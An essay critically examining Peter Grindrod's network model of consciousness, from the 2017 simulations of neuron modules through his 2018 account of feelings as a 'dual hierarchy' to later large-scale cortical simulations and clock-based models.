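# Peter Grindrod's network model of human consciousness and what it implies for machines

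## The problem of consciousness and the network simulations of 2017

Peter Grindrod's network model of consciousness is an attempt to explain human feelings by the wiring and timing of neurons in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. In the model, the cortex consists of a very large number of small, tightly connected groups of neurons, with looser connections between groups, and a feeling is a pattern of firing that this network settles into. Grindrod is a professor at Oxford's Mathematical Institute who has spent much of his career on the mathematics of biological systems and large networks. He published the model in 2018, building on simulations he and his Oxford colleague Tamsin Lee published in 2017, and has since extended it with other co-authors.

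### What needs explaining

The philosopher David Chalmers divides the questions about consciousness into easy ones and a hard one. The easy ones concern what the brain does, such as how it tells one object from another or directs attention. They may take decades to answer, but a mechanism would clearly answer them. The hard problem is why any of this processing comes with experience. *Cortex-Like Complex Systems* (Grindrod and Lester, 2021) quotes a common formulation, that a being is conscious when "there is something it is like to be that being".

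Two thought experiments illustrate the problem. The first concerns a philosophical zombie, an imagined being that is physically identical to a human but has no experience. Chalmers argues that if such a being is possible, the physical facts about a brain do not determine whether its owner feels anything. The second comes from Frank Jackson's 1986 article "What Mary Didn't Know". Mary is a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour vision while living in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. Jackson concluded that there is more to know than the physical facts.

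A disagreement about emergence, the appearance in a large system of properties that its parts lack, underlies both. Emergence is weak if complete knowledge of the parts would in principle be enough to work out the property, however long the calculation or simulation took, and strong if it would not. In *On human consciousness*, Grindrod (2018) quotes Chalmers's claim that there is "exactly one clear case of a strongly emergent phenomenon", consciousness, but disagrees. He writes that most mathematical modellers would doubt that strong emergence occurs anywhere. If a model failed to produce some property of the real system, they would blame the model.

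This means Grindrod has to start from neurons and work upwards. The 2017 simulations are the bottom layer of his model and cover only firing patterns, while the 2018 paper introduces feelings.

### Neurons, connections and delays

Models of brain activity tend to be either very coarse or very small. An EEG recording reduces the brain to about 64 communicating regions and reveals little about what the neurons are doing, while models that follow individual spikes often include only two or three neurons. In *On strongly connected networks with excitable-refractory dynamics and delayed coupling*, Grindrod and Lee (2017) modelled networks of tens or hundreds of neurons in which they could follow every spike.

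Grindrod and Lee began with a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows, in which each point is a neuron and each arrow is a one-way connection through which the first neuron can make the second fire. A large graph may contain many groups in which every neuron can reach every other by following arrows, possibly through several neurons in between. Such a group is a module, which they call a "strongly connected sub-graph". They take each module to be as large as possible, so that no neuron outside it is both upstream and downstream of it. Signals that leave a module therefore never come back, which makes it reasonable to simulate a module on its own. Grindrod relaxed this condition in 2018 so that feelings could act back on perception.

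A signal needs time to get from one neuron to the next: out along the first neuron's axon, across a synapse and in along a dendrite of the second. This transmission delay differs from connection to connection and is long compared with the spike itself. After firing, a neuron also goes through a refractory period, during which it cannot fire again. In the general form of the model, the state x_j of neuron j changes according to

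x_j′(t) = f(x_j(t)) + Σ h(x_j(t), x_i(t − l_ij)),

where the sum runs over all neurons i with an arrow to j. The function f describes how a neuron behaves by itself, h describes the push it gets from a neighbour, and l_ij is the transmission delay from i to j. For f one can use the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic description of the electrical spike. Solving thousands of such systems is expensive, though, because the spikes are so much faster than the delays.

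To simplify the simulation, Grindrod and Lee treated each spike as instantaneous and tracked only firing times. The simulation starts with a single neuron firing at time zero. The computer keeps a list of signals that are due to arrive, takes the earliest, and checks whether the receiving neuron is refractory. If it is, the signal has no effect. Otherwise the neuron fires, and the computer adds its outgoing signals to the list, each with its own delay. For example, if the refractory period is 20 and a neuron fires at time 62, a signal that arrives at 75 has no effect, but one that arrives at 90 makes the neuron fire again.

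The model neuron is very simple. One incoming spike is always enough to fire a neuron that has recovered, so inputs never have to add up, and no neuron can inhibit another. In the real cortex, summation and inhibition both matter a great deal. With the delays that Grindrod and Lee chose, activity cannot die out. Every delay is longer than the refractory period, so if a signal arrives while its target is still refractory, the target must have fired after the signal set off, and there is always a later spike somewhere. Grindrod later stressed that the delays must also vary, because most of the complexity disappears if they are all equal.

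### An example with 20 neurons

Once started, a module passes activity round its loops for ever. Grindrod and Lee expected the long-run pattern to be equivalent to a winding map on a torus, which is easier to picture as a clock with several hands turning at unrelated speeds. Brennan and Grindrod (2023), in *Generalised Kuramoto models with time-delayed phase-resetting for k-dimensional clocks*, define a k-dimensional clock as a set of k phases, each an angle between 0 and 2π, that advance at constant rates:

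φ_i(t) = φ_i(0) + ω_i t (mod 2π), for i = 1, …, k.

With k = 1, the state goes round a circle. With k = 2, it winds over the surface of a doughnut, and if the ratio of the two rates is irrational, it never returns exactly to its starting point, though it comes as close as you like. Mathematicians call this motion quasi-periodic. k is much smaller than the number of loops in the network because many loops interfere with each other or cancel out. Brennan and Grindrod suggest thinking of k as the number of longish loops that run independently of one another.

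Grindrod and Lee's example has 20 neurons, with an average of three connections in and three out. The refractory period is 20 units of time, and the delays are random numbers between 50 and 100. After a settling-in period, every neuron fires on average once every 22.08 units, so each one fires again almost as soon as it has recovered. About three signals reach it in that time, but only one has any effect. The spikes show no obvious period to the eye.

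Grindrod and Lee estimated k using only the intervals between spikes at one neuron. They could do this because, as the mathematician Floris Takens proved, the history of a single measurement is generally enough to reconstruct the shape of a whole system's long-run motion. In a summary on the Mathematical Institute's website, Lee and Grindrod give the example of the Lorenz attractor, a figure traced out by three changing variables. Plotting just one of them against time-shifted copies of itself produces a figure with the same topology.

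Grindrod and Lee treat 80 successive intervals as the coordinates of one point in an 80-dimensional space, then shift the window along by one interval at a time to get further points. The points form a cloud, and the eigenvalues of their correlation matrix measure how widely it spreads in each direction. Pure noise would give eigenvalues that decrease smoothly, but in the example they drop clearly after the fourteenth, so the cloud fits into 14 dimensions. A k-dimensional torus fits into a space of k + 1 dimensions (the surface of a doughnut is two-dimensional and sits in three-dimensional space), so Grindrod and Lee conclude that k is at most 14 and very likely 13.

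The figure of 13 is less certain than the 14. Grindrod and Lee mention that the reconstruction could need as many as 2k dimensions, which would make k equal to 7. A simple case also supports this, since the sum of k sine waves of different frequencies produces 2k non-zero eigenvalues. So the module might well be a clock with seven hands. This hardly matters for the argument that follows, which depends on how the number changes as modules get bigger.

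### The survey and the forcing test

For the survey, Grindrod and Lee generated 100 modules at each of a range of sizes and estimated the embedding dimension of every module (14 in the example). They kept the local structure the same, with about three connections in and out per neuron, delays between 50 and 100 and a refractory period of 30. A random graph with so few connections is rarely strongly connected, so they started from contrived networks that were strongly connected and repeatedly swapped connections in ways that preserved this property, until the networks looked more typical.

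Bigger modules had higher dimensions, but the dimension rose more slowly than the number of neurons. Grindrod and Lee conjecture that this comes from the architecture and the slow transmission, and that the exact equations for the neuron make little difference. When they solved the full equations with Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, they also saw modules settle into quasi-periodic motion, but they left a survey of that version for later work.

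A module in a brain would receive signals from other modules. To imitate this, Grindrod and Lee went back to their 20-neuron example and sent a spike to one of its neurons every p units of time, for many values of p, letting the module run for 100,000 firings. Over some ranges of p the module locked on to the input, repeating with the period of the input or a whole-number multiple of it. Between those ranges they observed no locking, either because the module had become chaotic or because its pattern took too long to repeat.

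So a module responds coherently to only some rhythms. Grindrod and Lee call these coherent responses modes. Modes are alternative firing patterns, spread over time and many neurons, that a module can settle into. They compare modes to competing hypotheses, one of which wins as more stimulation arrives. Grindrod adds that the winning mode involves some neurons more than others, and that this determines which downstream modules receive a signal.

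Grindrod also takes k to be the number of modes a module has. The simulations don't establish that. All the hands of a k-dimensional clock turn at the same time, whereas modes are supposed to exclude one another, and the forcing test covered a single module, so it didn't compare modules of different dimension. A clock with more hands plausibly has more ways of locking on to an input, but it is a guess that the number of modes exactly equals k.

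### Why many small modules

Grindrod and Lee draw a conclusion about evolution from the survey. Brains have limited volume and energy. If a module twice the size takes twice as much space and energy but yields less than twice the variety of behaviour, a brain does better with many small modules than with a few large ones. They liken this to a computer with several small processor cores instead of one large one.

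The saving is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that k grows as the logarithm of n, the number of neurons in the module, and that 10,000 neurons are available. Taking k = ln n for simplicity, the total over all modules comes out like this:

| Neurons per module | Number of modules | ln n | Total dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 6.9 | 69 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.6 | 461 |
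| 10 | 1,000 | 2.3 | 2,303 |
| 3 | 3,333 | 1.1 | 3,662 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 0.7 | 3,466 |

A hundred modules of 100 neurons have 50 times the total dimension of one module of 10,000. For a fixed number of neurons, the total depends on the dimension per neuron, (ln n)/n, where n is the number of neurons in each module. This is greatest at n = e, or about 2.7, and the best whole number is 3, so the argument, taken literally, favours a cortex made of three-neuron modules.

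Grindrod's later papers apply the argument to cortical columns, vertical groups of neurons in the cortex that he identifies with modules. He and his co-authors estimate that each column has about 10,000 neurons. In *Cognition and Consciousness Entwined*, Grindrod and Brennan (2023) write that two columns "of a minimum viable size" are better than one of double the size. Without that condition, the argument would favor ever smaller columns, so something other than the logarithm has to explain why a column of 5,000 neurons, or of 50, would not be viable.

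In a logarithmic formula k = a + b ln n, making a negative raises the best size. But to raise it to 10,000, the formula would have to give a dimension of zero at about 3,700 neurons and negative values below that, and the 20-neuron module already has a dimension of 7 or more on either reading of its eigenvalues. There is much better support for the other half of Grindrod and Brennan's claim, that columns are uniform in size, than for any explanation of the size. When a fixed number of neurons is shared among a fixed number of columns, equal shares give the largest total, because a logarithm rises ever more slowly.

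### How far the survey reaches

Logarithmic growth is less well established than the later papers suggest. In the 2017 paper, Grindrod and Lee claim only that growth is sublinear. The word "logarithmically" appears in their web summary, dated 12 April 2017, a week after the paper came out, and by 2018 Grindrod was saying that the paper had shown logarithmic growth. If k instead grew as the square root of n, which is also sublinear, small modules would still have an advantage, but a smaller one. A hundred modules of 100 neurons would have 10 times the total k of one module of 10,000, rather than the 50 times that logarithmic growth would give.

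The figures for k don't fit strict proportionality to log n very well either. Brennan and Grindrod put k at around 10 for a column of 10,000 neurons. If k is 13 for 20 neurons, as in the worked example, proportionality would make it 40 for 10,000, and even the lower reading of 7 would make it about 22. The example used a refractory period of 20 where the survey used 30, which may explain some of the gap.

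It is unclear how large the simulated modules were. Grindrod and Lee say that the number of neurons varied "over orders of magnitude", and that their method of swapping connections produced networks of "many hundreds of vertices". Brennan and Grindrod later wrote that the same work had simulated columns of up to 10,000 neurons. Going by the 2017 paper's description, a figure for a full-sized column is extrapolated from networks at most a tenth of that size.

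Density is a bigger worry than size. Grindrod and Lester estimate that about 70% of the possible connections inside a real column exist, which would give each neuron some 7,000 inputs from its own column, whereas the neurons in the survey had three. Under the firing rule of 2017, a neuron with three inputs in the worked example already waits only about 2 units after recovering before an input fires it again. With thousands of inputs, the wait would shrink to almost nothing, and every neuron would probably fire at close to its maximum rate, leaving very little variation in the intervals from which Grindrod and Lee estimate k. A more realistic neuron, one that needed many inputs at once and that other neurons could inhibit, might avoid this. But then the result for sparse networks of simple neurons would no longer be direct evidence about columns.

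Finally, neuroscientists dispute whether columns exist as distinct units. Grindrod counts them as some physical evidence for his architecture. Swindale (1990), in *Is the cerebral cortex modular?*, considered two candidates for a cortical module: the mini-column, a bundle of about 110 cells some 30 micrometres across, and the macro-column, which is up to about a millimetre wide. He argued there was very little real evidence for either. If both exist, the efficiency argument favours the smaller one. On the logarithmic rule, a cortex built from mini-columns of 110 cells would have about 46 times the total dimension of one with the same number of neurons in columns of 10,000.

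## The 2018 paper's account of feelings

In his 2018 paper, Grindrod takes modules and their modes as given and asks how a brain built from them could have feelings. He proposes that layers of modules recognise things in the outside world, from objects up to whole situations, and that further modules respond to combinations of what those layers have recognised. He argues that the firing patterns in these further modules are feelings. Most of this was already in a 2016 preprint, but he made a few important changes.

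### From winning modes to scenarios

Grindrod likens the competition between a module's modes to Bayesian comparison of hypotheses, in which you start with odds on rival explanations and update them with each new piece of evidence. Suppose you start with even odds on whether a song is by the Beatles or the Rolling Stones. If you hear a guitar phrase that is three times as likely in a Stones song, the odds become 3 to 1 for the Stones. A second, independent phrase of the same kind makes them 9 to 1. On Grindrod's account, a module does roughly this without calculating anything. Each new input strengthens some firing patterns and weakens others until one dominates.

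The 2017 simulations don't fully support the comparison. In their forcing test, Grindrod and Lee didn't apply competing rhythms or measure whether more evidence for one made its mode more likely to dominate. Their module responds differently to different rhythms, but it may not weigh evidence in anything like a Bayesian way.

Grindrod expects many modules together to behave in a way similar to the expectation-maximisation algorithm, a statistical method for sorting mixed signals by source. The algorithm alternates between estimating which source each signal came from and adjusting its description of each source to fit. In the preprint, Grindrod matches the estimating step to the competition between modes and the adjusting step to a slow retuning of the modes, driven by chemical rewards that strengthen active connections. In the 2018 version, he keeps only the general comparison and stresses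 that the brain behaves as if it contained such an algorithm but does not contain one. Such a brain would be good at choosing between interpretations on partial information and poor at logic and arithmetic. He sees support for that in the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on fast, biased judgements.

Recognition then proceeds in layers. Grindrod's example is an accident during a church service:

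| Layer | Physical elements | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | choirboy, flame, hair, shouting, burning smell, candle | 6 |
| Actions | candle burning, hair on fire, choirboy shouting | 3 |
| Narratives | the candle has set the choirboy's hair alight, and he is crying out in pain and fear | 1 |
| Scenarios | an accidental emergency, typical misbehaviour, an extreme event | 3 |

Each layer takes as input the winning modes of the layer below, along with memories and expectations. In a church, for example, you expect candles and choirboys, so you need less evidence to recognise them. Every layer works the same way, and Grindrod isn't committed to exactly four layers.

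Grindrod says there is no mystery in any of this, and for objects and actions that seems right. The narrative is less straightforward, because it already mentions pain and fear. Physical elements are supposed to be external, and he goes on to define feelings in terms of them. He could answer that "fear" here is only a label for how the choirboy behaves. But people probably recognise fear in others partly because they have felt it themselves, and in that case the physical elements don't come before the feelings.

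### Feelings as sets of physical elements

Objects such as flames can evoke the feeling of threat, but so can an action (hair catching fire), the whole narrative, or the scenario of an extreme event, so the feeling doesn't belong to any single layer. Grindrod concludes that feelings, which he calls mental elements, need a second hierarchy that lies across the first. He calls the pair a dual hierarchy. The word "dual" comes from the dual spaces of mathematical analysis, not from mind-body dualism.

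He builds the second hierarchy from the set S of all physical elements that a brain can perceive. Each mental element corresponds to the subset of S that evokes it. The set of all subsets of S, called its power set, is much larger than S. The church example has 13 physical elements, and each can be in or out of a subset, so there are 2^13 = 8,192 possible subsets. Threat might correspond to the subset {flame, burning smell, hair on fire, an extreme event}.

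In the preprint, Grindrod equated the mental elements with the whole power set. That would give the church example 8,192 feelings, including one for {candle, hair} and one for the empty set, which nothing evokes. In 2018 he claimed only that the mental elements match some part of the power set, which is more plausible, but he gave no rule for which sets correspond to feelings. He also dropped the preprint's rule that assigned each feeling to a layer based on the layers of the physical elements in its set.

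The revised claim has very little content as pure set theory, because any collection of up to 8,192 things, feelings or not, can be matched one to one with some part of this power set. *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023) proposes a stricter standard, under which a mathematical structure is a structure of experience only if something in experience corresponds to it, which one checks by looking at how experiences vary. Sets can overlap and contain one another, so for the power set to meet this standard, feelings would have to be related in similar ways. Grindrod does suggest that similar combinations of physical elements produce similar feelings, but a car crash and a near miss share almost all their physical elements, and the horror of one isn't much like the relief of the other.

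The definition is also ambiguous, because Grindrod writes that the elements of a set evoke a feeling "in combination(s)". If all the elements in the set for threat have to be present, a growling dog can never evoke threat, but if any one of them is enough, every lit candle evokes it. The definition needs a list of alternative combinations, such as "flame with hair on fire, or shouting with a burning smell". Such a list is a set of sets, and 13 physical elements allow 2^8,192 possible lists, a number with 2,467 digits.

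Grindrod mentions the set of functions on the physical elements as an alternative, and thinks the choice hardly matters. It matters here because a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each element just specifies a subset, whereas a function that assigns 0 or 1 to each combination of elements would solve the problem.

The wiring he describes can handle this better than his set theory can. In the network, a mental element is a mode of a module that receives signals from several modules that recognise physical elements. Which mode wins can depend on the whole combination of signals. He adds that physical modes that nearly always occur together could, through repeated use, come to share a connection to a mental module.

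### Three reasons for calling them feelings

In the model so far, the brain has internal states that respond to combinations of events. Grindrod gives three reasons to think these states are feelings.

Grindrod begins with the observation about threat. He argues that because feelings can't always be placed within the physical hierarchy, they must exist across it. This shows at most that a feeling isn't a single object, action, narrative or scenario. Many things that nobody feels also lie across the layers. For example, the category of insurance risks could include a candle, a fire and an extreme event.

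His second reason is that every feeling was first a response to some combination of external events, and we can have it again by perceiving or remembering the right combination. We can make ourselves feel disgust or awe only by thinking of something disgusting or awe-inspiring, because we can't produce the feeling directly. He concludes that feelings "are really just a classification of combinations of physical elements".

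The account doesn't justify its step from what evokes a feeling to what the feeling is. Someone could list everything that sets off a smoke alarm (fire, steam, burnt toast) without knowing what the alarm sounds like. Similarly, a list of what evokes threat doesn't explain why threat feels like anything, which is the hard problem.

In a thought experiment that goes back to John Locke, the same objects evoke an experience that two people both call blue, but one of them experiences what the other would call yellow. The two people have identical sets but different experiences. Grindrod could reply that their firing patterns would also have to differ, but then the firing pattern would determine the feeling, and the set would determine only when it occurs. The 2018 paper uses both definitions as if they were the same.

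In a passage of the preprint that he later left out, Grindrod conceded that you may need to be in the right state of mind to have a certain feeling, and he counted that state of mind as one more component of the set. This would explain why the same joke amuses you one day and annoys you another. It also means that the set may contain moods, which are themselves feelings, so its elements are no longer purely physical unless one can define the moods without circularity.

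The third reason is meant to rule out any extra ingredient. If a feeling did depend on something besides physical elements, Grindrod asks, what caused it the first time? If it came through the senses or from the body, it was physical information and so defines physical elements. Otherwise the brain must have produced it spontaneously, either from noise or from an instability, in which a uniform state breaks up into a pattern by itself. But he says that such patterns, unlike feelings, can't be called up again at will. He therefore limits the word "feelings" to "those subjective experiences that can be relived at will", which rules out noise and instability as their source.

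With that restriction, part of the conclusion becomes true by definition. If spontaneous patterns can't be relived at will, and only what can be relived at will is a feeling, then no feeling is a spontaneous pattern, whatever happens in the brain. The restriction also excludes too much. Grindrod and Brennan list pain among the sensations they want to explain and repeat that people can bring sensations to mind by thinking of past events, but most people can remember a toothache without feeling the pain again.

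The premise about spontaneous patterns is also doubtful. If you heat a thin layer of oil from below, an instability breaks it up into roughly hexagonal cells. You can't choose exactly where each cell will form, but you can produce hexagons whenever you like by turning on the heat. A brain could likewise produce an experience reliably through an instability, as long as the person could bring about the right conditions.

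### Hallucinations as a counterexample

People do seem to have experiences of this kind. Those who take mescaline or LSD often see lattices, cobwebs, tunnels and spirals, the four groups into which the psychologist Heinrich Klüver sorted simple hallucinations. *A Mathematical Theory of Visual Hallucination Patterns* (Ermentrout and Cowan, 1979) explains them by an instability in the visual cortex. It mentions an experiment in which LSD caused visual hallucinations in 13 of 16 blind people, some of whom had no eyes, so the images can't have come from the retina.

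Ermentrout and Cowan treat the cortex as a flat sheet of excitatory and inhibitory neurons, and use a parameter λ for its excitability. In their model, a small ripple of activity with spatial frequency ω changes in size over time as e^(νt), where the growth rate ν depends on λ and ω. When λ is low, ν is negative at every frequency, so all ripples die out and the cortex stays at rest. As λ rises, ν first becomes positive at one particular frequency, ω₀. Ripples with a spacing of 2π/ω₀ then grow from tiny fluctuations into regular stripes, squares or hexagons.

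Away from the centre of vision, a point at distance r and angle θ in the visual field maps to a point on the cortex with coordinates proportional to ln r and θ. Straight stripes on the cortex therefore appear to the person as concentric circles, rays or spirals, depending on the direction of the stripes. These are Klüver's tunnels, funnels and spirals.

This directly challenges Grindrod, who says this type of pattern formation can't give rise to feelings. Ermentrout and Cowan also describe the forms as "apparently context-free and independent of previous experiences", whereas Grindrod's mental elements depend on what a person has perceived and remembered.

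The hallucinations don't require drugs, either. *Stroboscopically induced visual hallucinations* (Hewitt, Amaya and colleagues, 2025) reviews two centuries of research on similar patterns that people see with their eyes closed in front of a bright light flashing about 5 to 50 times a second. Jan Purkinje described them in 1819, after waving his hand between a candle and his closed eyes. Laboratories reproduce them easily. Anyone with a strobe light can repeat the experience at will, at least in Grindrod's sense that we can re-experience a feeling by perceiving its cause again.

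Grindrod could reply that the flicker is a physical element and that the hallucination is the mental element for the set {flicker}. This would keep hallucinations inside the model, but then he could no longer say that experiences can't arise from patterns the brain forms by itself. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the experiment in *Sensory dynamics of visual hallucinations in the normal population*, in which a flickering ring made people see grey blobs moving round it. The blobs switched direction although the flicker stayed the same, so one set of physical elements evoked two different experiences. The switching fits the idea of competing modes quite well, so it counts against defining feelings by sets of physical elements more than against the neural part of the model.

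The strength of the counterexample depends partly on whether Ermentrout and Cowan were right about the mechanism, and the evidence on flicker is mixed. Hewitt and colleagues report that people see many more kinds of pattern than the theory predicts. In mice, flickering light produces geometric activity in the visual cortex, but as standing waves rather than the self-organised patterns of the theory. A standing wave driven by flicker is closer to a module locking on to an input, which Grindrod's model allows. Hallucinations caused by drugs and migraines are harder for his model to explain, since they involve no rhythmic input. *Hallucinations at the interface of philosophy and the empirical sciences* describes a family of explanations in which early visual areas become active without a stimulus and the rest of the brain processes the activity as if it were real input.

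Grindrod doesn't deny that such activity occurs, but he calls it a functional breakdown rather than part of the organism's regular experience. He may well be right about the mechanism, but someone with a migraine still sees the zigzags, and a theory of why people have experiences has to cover those that come from malfunctions.

### What feelings would be for

Apart from the three reasons, Grindrod argues that feelings are useful. He compares them to latent variables, hidden internal states that change how a system responds to its inputs. In a hidden Markov model, a standard tool in statistics, a system is always in one of several states that nobody can observe directly. One set of probabilities governs how it switches between states, and another governs what it does in each.

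Imagine a deer that hears a rustle in the grass. It is either calm or afraid, and its behaviour might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| State | Keeps grazing | Looks up | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Afraid | 5% | 15% | 80% |

The sound is the same in both rows. An observer can't see the deer's fear but can infer it. If the two states were equally likely beforehand and the deer runs, the odds are 80 to 1 that it was afraid.

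Fear helps the deer respond faster. Suppose a sound could have 20 causes and the deer has 5 possible responses, which makes 100 pairs to consider. If fear leaves only 3 causes and 2 responses worth considering (run or fight, say), there are 6 pairs. Grindrod argues that without such a state, an animal would need a huge amount of evidence to switch from one kind of behaviour to another. But fear also biases the deer's response, so a frightened deer will sometimes run from a bird. Feelings in turn affect perception, so that panic influences what an animal takes even simple objects to be.

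This is a good argument for having internal states that affect perception and action, but it doesn't show that anyone has to feel them. For decades, speech-recognition programs used hidden Markov models, whose latent states were useful but, as far as anyone supposes, not felt. Grindrod writes that even zombies and robot minds would do best with a wide range of latent states. If so, evolution could favour fear as a state that makes a deer run, but the experience of fear would still need a separate explanation.

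He also points to optimisation, where a "dual" problem is often easier to solve than the original. In linear programming, for instance, if the original problem is how much of each product a factory should make, the dual is what each raw material is worth. A theorem guarantees that if either problem has a best solution, so does the other, and that the two optimal values are equal. Grindrod proves nothing similar about the physical and mental hierarchies, so the comparison only suggests that a second system might help.

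### Who has to prove what

Grindrod anticipates the objection that he hasn't shown that mental elements are feelings. He replies that he doesn't have to, and that critics must produce "any one single facet of any subjective experience" that the dual hierarchy could not represent. He ends the preprint with the same challenge, but in 2018 he added that the hierarchy is realised in the architecture and dynamics of neurons, which gives critics a more definite claim to dispute.

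Asking critics for a counterexample is a fair way to test the claim that the model can represent every feeling, since nobody can check all feelings one by one and a single counterexample would refute it. But representing feelings is easy. Just 300 physical elements have about 2 × 10^90 subsets, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so there will always be an unused subset to assign to any feeling a critic brings up. That assignment need not capture anything of the feeling itself, just as a library catalogue can number every novel without containing the stories. Grindrod's definition also excludes any feeling that can't be relived at will, so critics can't use one as a counterexample.

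Grindrod still has to defend the claim that mental elements are feelings, because a critic can accept that every feeling has its own set and firing pattern and yet ask why the pattern is felt. By 2023 he had come closer to accepting this. Grindrod and Brennan write that there is "still an explanatory gap" and that they can't be sure the modes cause the sensations.

Grindrod also calls the dual hierarchy one of a number of "straw man" models that could be built from tight groups of neurons. Modellers use the phrase for a first draft that they offer for others to criticise. Such a draft would be more useful if it made a prediction that could fail. His suggestion that similar combinations produce similar feelings comes closest to such a prediction. A researcher could write down the sets for several feelings in advance, use their overlaps to predict which feelings should be most alike, and then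 ask people whether they are.

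## Larger simulations and the response to the work, 2019 to 2026

Grindrod and Lee simulated one module at a time, and the 2018 paper presented no new simulations. Grindrod and his co-authors then connected many modules and looked for modes of the whole network. In a 2019 conference talk, *Large scale simulations of information processing within the human cortex*, Grindrod set out a plan to model the cortex with 1 to 10 billion neurons, stimulate the model in many different ways, and work backwards from its responses to its internal states. Any states found this way would be candidates for feelings.

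### A grid of modules

Grindrod and Lester arrange their modules in a square grid. Neurons are densely connected within each module, and a few connections join random neurons in neighbouring modules. In the 2017 work, all the transmission delays were longer than the refractory period, but here the average delay is about as long as the refractory period. A signal that travels from one neuron to another and back can still arrive after the first neuron has recovered.

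Their main example is a 32 by 32 grid of modules with 1,024 neurons each, or 1.05 million in total. Each neuron has about 750 incoming and 750 outgoing connections, roughly 73% of the maximum possible within a module. This is far closer to a real column than the three connections per neuron in the 2017 survey. However, they don't estimate k for these modules, so it is still unclear whether a dense module behaves like a k-dimensional clock.

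Recording every spike of a million neurons would produce an enormous amount of data, so Grindrod and Lester record only one neuron in each module. In each experiment they send one of these recorded neurons a spike every p units of time, as in the 2017 forcing test. They run 1,024 experiments on the same network, one for each recorded neuron, changing only which neuron receives the spikes.

They summarise each experiment as a list of 1,024 phases. A neuron's phase is the point in the cycle of length p at which it fires, relative to the average over all the watched neurons. The distance between two experiments is the sum of the differences between their phases, each measured the short way round the cycle. For example, if p is 20 and a neuron's phase is 1 in one experiment and 19 in another, the difference is 2, not 18.

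A single phase is a good summary of a neuron that fires once per cycle. If the network hasn't locked on to the input, as happened for some values of p in the 2017 forcing test, a neuron's firing can drift through the cycle, and a single phase summarizes it less well.

Finally, Grindrod and Lester group the experiments by Ward clustering. This method starts with each experiment in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the squared distances within clusters. Stopping at different points gives 8 large clusters, or 24 smaller ones inside those. They interpret each cluster as a mode of the whole network and call the modes "prime candidates for qualia, sensations and feelings".

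### What the clusters show

Grindrod and Lester acknowledge that a clustering method will find clusters in almost any data. To test their own method, they replaced 10%, 20% or 30% of the distances between experiments with random draws from the full set of distances, or shuffled all the distances, and then clustered the altered data. The real data formed tighter clusters than the altered data. The difference was greatest at 50 to 100 clusters and disappeared above about 300, so the test gives no particular reason to choose 8 or 24 clusters.

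A bigger problem is that data with no separate groups can pass the test. If 1,024 points are evenly spaced along a line and the line is cut into 8 equal pieces, only 1/512 of the total squared distance between points lies within the pieces. If the distances are shuffled first, 8 groups of the same size contain about 1/8 of the total. The evenly spaced points pass easily, although every cut is arbitrary. So the test shows that the responses have some structure, but not that they fall into distinct modes.

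This matters because the modules are on a grid. If activity spreads outwards from the stimulated neuron, stimulating two neighbouring modules will produce similar phases, and the similarity will fall off with distance. Ward clustering would then just divide the grid into neighbourhoods. One could check whether the members of each cluster are neighbours, or whether the response jumps from one pattern to another as the stimulus is moved gradually. Grindrod and Lester report neither check in the 2021 paper. They also conclude that modes are necessarily present in a wide class of modular systems, which is a lot to infer from one randomly generated network.

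Even if the clusters are distinct, the clustering method produces some of the properties that the later papers attribute to modes. Grindrod and Brennan describe modes as competing and locking one another out, and they suggest that large modes could be emotions and smaller ones qualia, such as the blueness of blue. But Ward clustering always puts each experiment in exactly one cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. Testing whether modes compete would require stimulating the network with two rival rhythms at once.

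The experiments also don't test whether a mode biases the response to whatever comes next, which is what feelings are supposed to do. That would require putting the network into different modes and then giving it the same new stimulus, but each run in the published experiments had one unchanging stimulus. I think this test would be the most useful experiment to do next, since it needs no new machinery and the result could go against the theory.

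The clusters also don't show that real brains have such modes. Brennan and Grindrod call the modes inaccessible unless someone could reverse engineer a human brain, but a coarser comparison is possible. In *Whole-Brain Models to Explore Altered States of Consciousness from the Bottom Up*, Cofré, Herzog and colleagues (2020) propose building models whose output researchers can compare directly with brain recordings. One measure they recommend is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which reflects how hard a signal is to compress. Researchers have used it to study anaesthesia, sleep and psychedelic states. In another version, they first disturb the brain with a magnetic pulse, much as Grindrod and Lester disturb their network. Applying these measures to the simulated network could show whether it behaves like a conscious brain, but not whether it feels anything.

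### How large the simulations were

The largest network in the 2021 paper has 10.24 million neurons, in 1,024 modules of 10,000, with about 75 billion connections. Grindrod and Lester ran it on SpiNNaker, a computer with a million processor cores at the University of Manchester. Each module is as big as a real cortical column, but the cortex has about a million columns, so the network is roughly a thousandth the size of a cortex. The clusters in the paper come from the smaller network of 1.05 million neurons.

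Grindrod and Lester wrote that a full simulation with 10 billion neurons was still a "desire". Two years later, Grindrod and Brennan wrote that the earlier work had simulated the whole cortex. Brennan and Grindrod likewise refer to supercomputer simulations of about 10 billion neurons, but the only runs with many columns they cite are those of 2021.

SpiNNaker also limits the delays to between 1 and 144 time steps. If they have to be whole numbers of steps, the simulations break Grindrod's rule that delays shouldn't be multiples of a basic interval. With 144 possible values, the loss of complexity is probably much smaller than if all delays were equal. IBM had simulated 64 million neurons by 2019, but with the same delay on every connection.

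### Columns as clocks

Simulating every neuron is slow, so Brennan and Grindrod replaced each column with a k-dimensional clock. They adapted the Kuramoto model, a standard model of synchronisation in which each oscillator has one phase and continuously affects the phases of others. In their version, each oscillator has several phases and affects others only through occasional signals.

Left alone, the clocks run as before, with phases φ advancing at constant rates ω. Each connection from a clock A to a clock B has a trigger, a delay and a reset. When one particular phase of A reaches a set angle, A sends a signal. If this happens at time t and the delay is δ, then at time t + δ all k phases of B jump to fixed values r:

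φ_B(t + δ) = r.

The clocks sit on a grid, and nearby ones are more likely to be connected. The probability of a connection in a given direction is exp(−z²/2), where z is the distance between the clocks. This is 61% for immediate neighbours, 14% at a distance of two and 1% at a distance of three.

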